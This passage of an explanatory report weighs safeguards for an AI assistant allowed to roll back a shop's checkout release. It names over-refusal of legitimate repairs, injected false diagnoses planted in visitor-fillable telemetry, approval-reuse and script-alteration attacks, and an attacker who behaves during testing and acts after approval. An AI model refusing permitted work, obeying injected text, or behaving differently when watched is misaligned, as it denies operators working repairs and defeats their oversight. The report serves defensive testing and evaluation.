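| A visitor's text cannot cause a rollback | The decision uses only memory readings and release records | Tests with false diagnoses in every field that visitors can fill | A new log field or data source |
| The assistant can make no other change unattended | The gate checks the exact script and its target | Attempts to alter the script or reuse an approval | New gate rules or a new deployment tool |
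| The shop can reverse the rollback | Both releases can read the same stored orders | Timed rehearsals in both directions | A new format for stored orders |
| A harmful rollback will not go unnoticed | A monitor calls an engineer if payments do not recover | Rehearsals of a rollback that does not help | A change to the monitoring |
| Harm is rare enough | The trials resemble real incidents | At least 100 independent trials without harm | A new model, prompt or kind of fault |

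The evidence in the first row has a gap. Visitors can't write to the memory readings, but they may be able to raise them by flooding the checkout with requests, so the shop should compare memory use per request with that of the previous release. Most of the tests also use the same copy of the checkout service, so one flaw in that copy could undermine the evidence in several rows.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) explains that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and a change process that people manage. An AI assistant can break all three assumptions, for example if a provider updates the model overnight. The shop should therefore return to human approval whenever one of the changes listed in the last column occurs, until somebody has repeated the affected tests.

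### Evidence thins as authority rises

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for an assistant by the setting in which somebody evaluated it. The examples below are invented.

| Grade | Setting | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Concept | That the design is feasible | A diagram of the policy gate |
| E1 | Benchmark | How well systems handle prepared cases | Engineers create a leak in a test copy and the assistant repairs it |
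| E2 | Production replay | How well it handles real past cases, with hindsight | The assistant diagnoses last year's incidents from saved telemetry |
| E3 | Deployment or user study | That people use it | On-call engineers consult it for three months |
| E4 | Controlled outcome | Whether recovery improves, and at what cost in harm | The assistant handles half of the suitable incidents, chosen at random |

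A November 2026 survey audited 22 systems that use language models. Fourteen were advisers, six were read-only investigators, and two could make changes on their own within fixed limits. None was a supervised operator. Twelve had E3 evidence, but mostly for advice or investigation.

The two systems with write authority are Nissist and STRATUS. Nissist carries out steps from troubleshooting guides if its tools support them, and leaves the rest to engineers. It was tested in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS has been tested only on benchmarks. It can undo its own changes, and its developers guarantee that it won't make the service worse, provided that nothing else changes the system at the same time and every undo works exactly. The first condition could easily fail during an outage, when several engineers may be making changes.

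Neither system has E4 evidence, so no controlled comparison shows that either restores live services faster or more safely than engineers do. Bilal and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey, where the evidence was fairly strong for reading and diagnosis but much weaker for making changes.

Evidence is harder to collect for assistants with more authority because testing them on a live service exposes customers to their mistakes. An assistant that only gives advice can be tested in a replay, where wrong answers harm nobody. The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found is for Narya, which is not among the 22. Narya predicts failures and takes preventive actions from a small fixed set, and its operators compared outcomes in production over fifteen months. Its narrow range of actions made the experiment safe enough to run, but the result can't be extended to an assistant with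 wider powers.

Some assistants also make changes outside published trials. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes one that had run for six months on a production cluster. Whether a tool needs human approval depends partly on how reversible its actions are. The developers added seven layers of protection in response to specific incidents. This is evidence that such an assistant can stay in service, but also that this one's first design was not safe enough.

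The shop can collect evidence in stages, first by replaying old incidents and then by letting the assistant make repairs in a test copy. In the next stage, shadow mode, the assistant investigates live alerts and records what it would do, but changes nothing. The assistant would roll back a small part of the live service only after these stages. Zhao and colleagues insist that claims about an assistant never go beyond the most demanding setting in which it was evaluated. They also treat wider authority as revocable, and would return an assistant to shadow mode if, for example, its unsupported actions increased.

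### Does recovery work in real use?

The shop's claim depends on being able to reverse a mistaken rollback. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched for public evidence on recovery mechanisms in 50 agent harnesses and runtimes, the software that runs a model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. The search found 128 reports of somebody using such a mechanism in real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial recovery, 45 described a failure, and 10 were unclear.

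Mechanisms that restore an earlier state had the worst record. Resuming from a saved checkpoint led to full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. Human approval led to full recovery in 7 of 22 and failed in 9. Logs led to full recovery in 7 of 25 and never failed outright, because they let people diagnose and repair the problem.

Hapuarachchi warns against reading these numbers as failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is on GitHub, where people mostly post when something breaks. Language models also did the initial classification, although he checked every final label. Most of the harnesses are coding tools, whose undo function differs from reinstalling a release.

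The individual cases are still useful. One user undid an agent's bad edit and lost their own unsaved work with it. Similarly, the shop's rollback could remove an emergency fix that a colleague had added to release 8.2. No harness offered a way to reverse an agent's effects on outside systems. Returning to release 8.1 would not refund customers whom release 8.2 had charged twice, so the rehearsal should include finding and correcting those payments.

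Few organisations seem to rehearse incidents involving AI. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports that only four of the 25 technology and security leaders surveyed had tested one.

### A test for each safeguard

To test provenance, a reviewer picks past recommendations at random and traces every factual claim to its source. For the checkout rollback, she would repeat query 311, compare the result with the stored hash and check who could have written the readings. She should include recommendations that turned out to be right, because a correct conclusion can rest on faulty reasoning. Zhao and colleagues cite results from OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 failures with known causal steps. Accuracy was 76.0% for naming the right service, but fell to 61.5% when the path to it also had to be verified, and was 20.7% for identifying the complete set of root causes.

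To test **source separation**, the tester creates a real memory leak in a test copy of the checkout and plants a false diagnosis in each telemetry field that a visitor can fill. The planted text should read like a plausible explanation with a matching repair, not like a crude command. The tester then repeats the runs without the text to find out which mistakes the assistant makes anyway. These may be common. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, misunderstood tasks accounted for 47.7% of 6,015 harmful runs and injected instructions for 25.4%, though the shares depend on the mix of tasks.

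To test authorisation, the tester approves a harmless rollback, lets it run and submits the same approval again. She also tries to change the script after approval and to use the approval for another server. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated four attacks of this kind, with 20 trials each. When the approval was not tied to the exact action, the attack succeeded in every trial. Asking the approver for a one-time code did not stop an attacker from changing the action's details, because the code contains no information about the action.

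**An operator can test the audit log by having an outsider reconstruct an incident from it.** Someone who was not involved receives only the log and answers fixed questions: who allowed the rollback and under which rule, what the assistant had read, and which script ran on which servers. The operator compares the answers with a sealed account by the people who ran the exercise. The operator should also remove an entry from a copy of the log to see whether the outsider notices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise defines auditability by whether authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions, not just by whether logs exist.

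Checking only that a log exists would miss many gaps. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) contains 64 artificial cases with records of varying quality. Checks that looked only for a trace, or only for the expected fields, wrongly accepted the evidence as sufficient in 75% of them. A scorer that examined each property separately never made this mistake, but its average accuracy was only 56%, so software can't yet replace the outsider. In the survey that Faye reports, 11 of the 25 leaders acknowledged gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done.

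The tests can also break. Jing deliberately damaged part of his system to test whether it would refuse to act. After a software change, one kind of damage no longer took effect, and the measured refusal rate fell from 87.5% to 81.2% even though the system was no less safe. Testers should confirm that each planted fault is present before they record a result.

### Defining the measures

The shop needs at least four measures, because an assistant can do well on one by doing badly on another.

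| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Attacks that produced the attacker's result, divided by all attacks that could have worked |
| Benign actions refused | Legitimate actions refused, divided by all legitimate actions attempted |
| Evidence completeness | Required records present, divided by all records required |
| Time to restore service | Time from the alert until the service meets its objective and has cleared its backlog |

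An assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. SABER therefore gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when the task had a clear and safe solution. An assistant can also shorten its average repair time by attempting only easy incidents, so Zhao and colleagues want operators to report how many incidents were eligible as well as how many it attempted. Unnecessary changes are another hidden problem. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for recovery assistants, counts every call that could change the system as a risk but does not penalise reads.

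*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a framework for automated cyber defence, proposes a pass mark of 0.95 for evidence completeness, as an adjustable default that has not been tested in the field. The checkout rollback requires ten log entries, so one missing entry gives 0.9 and fails. If the score is calculated over twenty such rollbacks, the shop would still pass with ten of the 200 entries missing, and those ten could be half of all the approvals. It would be safer to require every approval and execution entry and apply the 0.95 mark to the rest.

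### How much do clean tests prove?

Suppose the assistant completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The live permission checks of Ma and colleagues were correct on all 112 operations. Even if those operations had been a random sample of real ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 2.7%, so a failure rate of one in 40 would still be plausible. One failure in the 112 trials would raise the bound to about 4.2%. With only 20 trials and no failures, the bound is about 14%. Getting it below 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a failure.

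The trials have to be independent and resemble what the assistant will meet in use. Running one planted message 112 times shows little about how the assistant would handle a different message. Past incidents are a better source of trials, although they leave out faults that nobody has seen.

Attackers cause two further problems. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had a 2.7% chance of success, fifty independent attempts would succeed at least once about three times in four. He can also wait. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, analyses an attacker who leaves the system alone during testing and acts only after approval. If nobody checks the system afterwards, the expected number of additional harmful events is

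$$N\,(v - c)\,q$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions after approval, $v$ and $c$ are the rates of harm with and without the attack, and $q$ is the probability that the system passes the test when nobody attacks it. Suppose the shop's assistant has a 95% chance of passing, and an attacker can raise the rate of harmful rollbacks from 1% to 30%. In 40 rollbacks, the attacker would cause about 11 additional harmful ones. A stricter test can reduce this number only by lowering $q$, so it would fail sound assistants more often.

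Monitoring after approval helps. In Singh's simulated tasks, a monitor that could permanently withdraw approval cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and current score. The assistant also carried out fewer tasks because it lost its permission.

### What do the safeguards cost?

The checkout case took 40 minutes, from the alert at 14:40 to the confirmed recovery at 15:20. The assistant took eight minutes to investigate, the engineer took four to approve, and the rollback took another four. The service then took 24 minutes to recover and clear its backlog. Removing the approval would have saved a tenth of the total time. At night, when the shop may have to phone two engineers, approval could easily take 15 minutes or more.

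Refusals also take up engineers' time. If the shop refused legitimate actions as often as Jing's system did, at 11.1%, four or five of every 40 good repairs would need an engineer's help. Jing's gate adds no model costs because it doesn't use a model, whereas asking a hosted model for a verdict cost him $0.22 on average, and the most expensive verdict cost roughly 400 times as much as the cheapest. At 300 decisions a day, the average comes to $66 a day. Storing the log entries costs very little by comparison, unless the shop also keeps screenshots.

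Staff time is harder to estimate. Engineers have to classify log fields, maintain the gate's rules, rehearse recoveries and keep runbooks current, and published measurements of this work are scarce. Some of this work also shortens repairs. According to *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), Google reports that a good playbook cuts the average repair time to about a third. The shop needs current runbooks whether or not it uses an assistant, so only part of their cost is attributable to the safeguards.

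### Should the shop approve rollbacks in advance?

The shop can compare the minutes it would save with the minutes it might lose. Let $w$ be the delay that approval adds, $H$ the additional outage from a harmful rollback, and $p$ the share of unattended rollbacks that do harm an engineer would have prevented. Approval in advance saves time on average if

$$p < \frac{w}{H}$$

| Additional outage from a harmful rollback | Break-even rate by day (4-minute wait) | Break-even rate at night (15-minute wait) |
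|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| 8 hours | 0.8% | 3.1% |

If the damage from a harmful rollback lasts two hours, 112 clean trials would support advance approval both day and night. If it lasts eight hours, the same trials would support advance approval only at night. These times are invented, and the formula leaves out lost data and reopened security holes. It still shows why a database downgrade is a poor candidate for advance approval, since the damage could last for days.

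There are other arguments for standing rules besides speed. Several people can examine a rule during the day, with test results in front of them, and fewer routine requests would leave the on-call engineer more attention for unusual ones. When an action is narrow, frequent and reversible, an operator can also collect evidence of its real outcomes, as Narya's operators did.

However, a command may be reversible even when its effects are not, as with the customers whom release 8.2 charged twice. An attacker can study a standing rule and wait for a moment when the permitted action would do harm. Engineers who rarely handle rollbacks may also lose the practice they need when the assistant fails.

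Current practice is cautious. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes letting an assistant read production data freely, requiring approval for every change to it, and refusing deletions outright. *ARBITER* (2026) describes a controller with a confidence threshold for automatic approval, but its developers required human approval in all their experiments. In the survey Faye reports, none of the 19 organisations with agents in production let them take high-risk actions without human involvement.

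Advance approval for the checkout rollback justifies a trial once shadow mode has gone well. The shop could begin during working hours, with a two-minute delay in which the on-call engineer can cancel. It should also install a circuit breaker, which *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends, to stop the assistant and call a human after repeated failed repairs, after repeated refusals by the gate, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that raised the alert. The shop should extend the permission to nights last, because they offer the greatest saving but have the fewest people around to notice a mistake.
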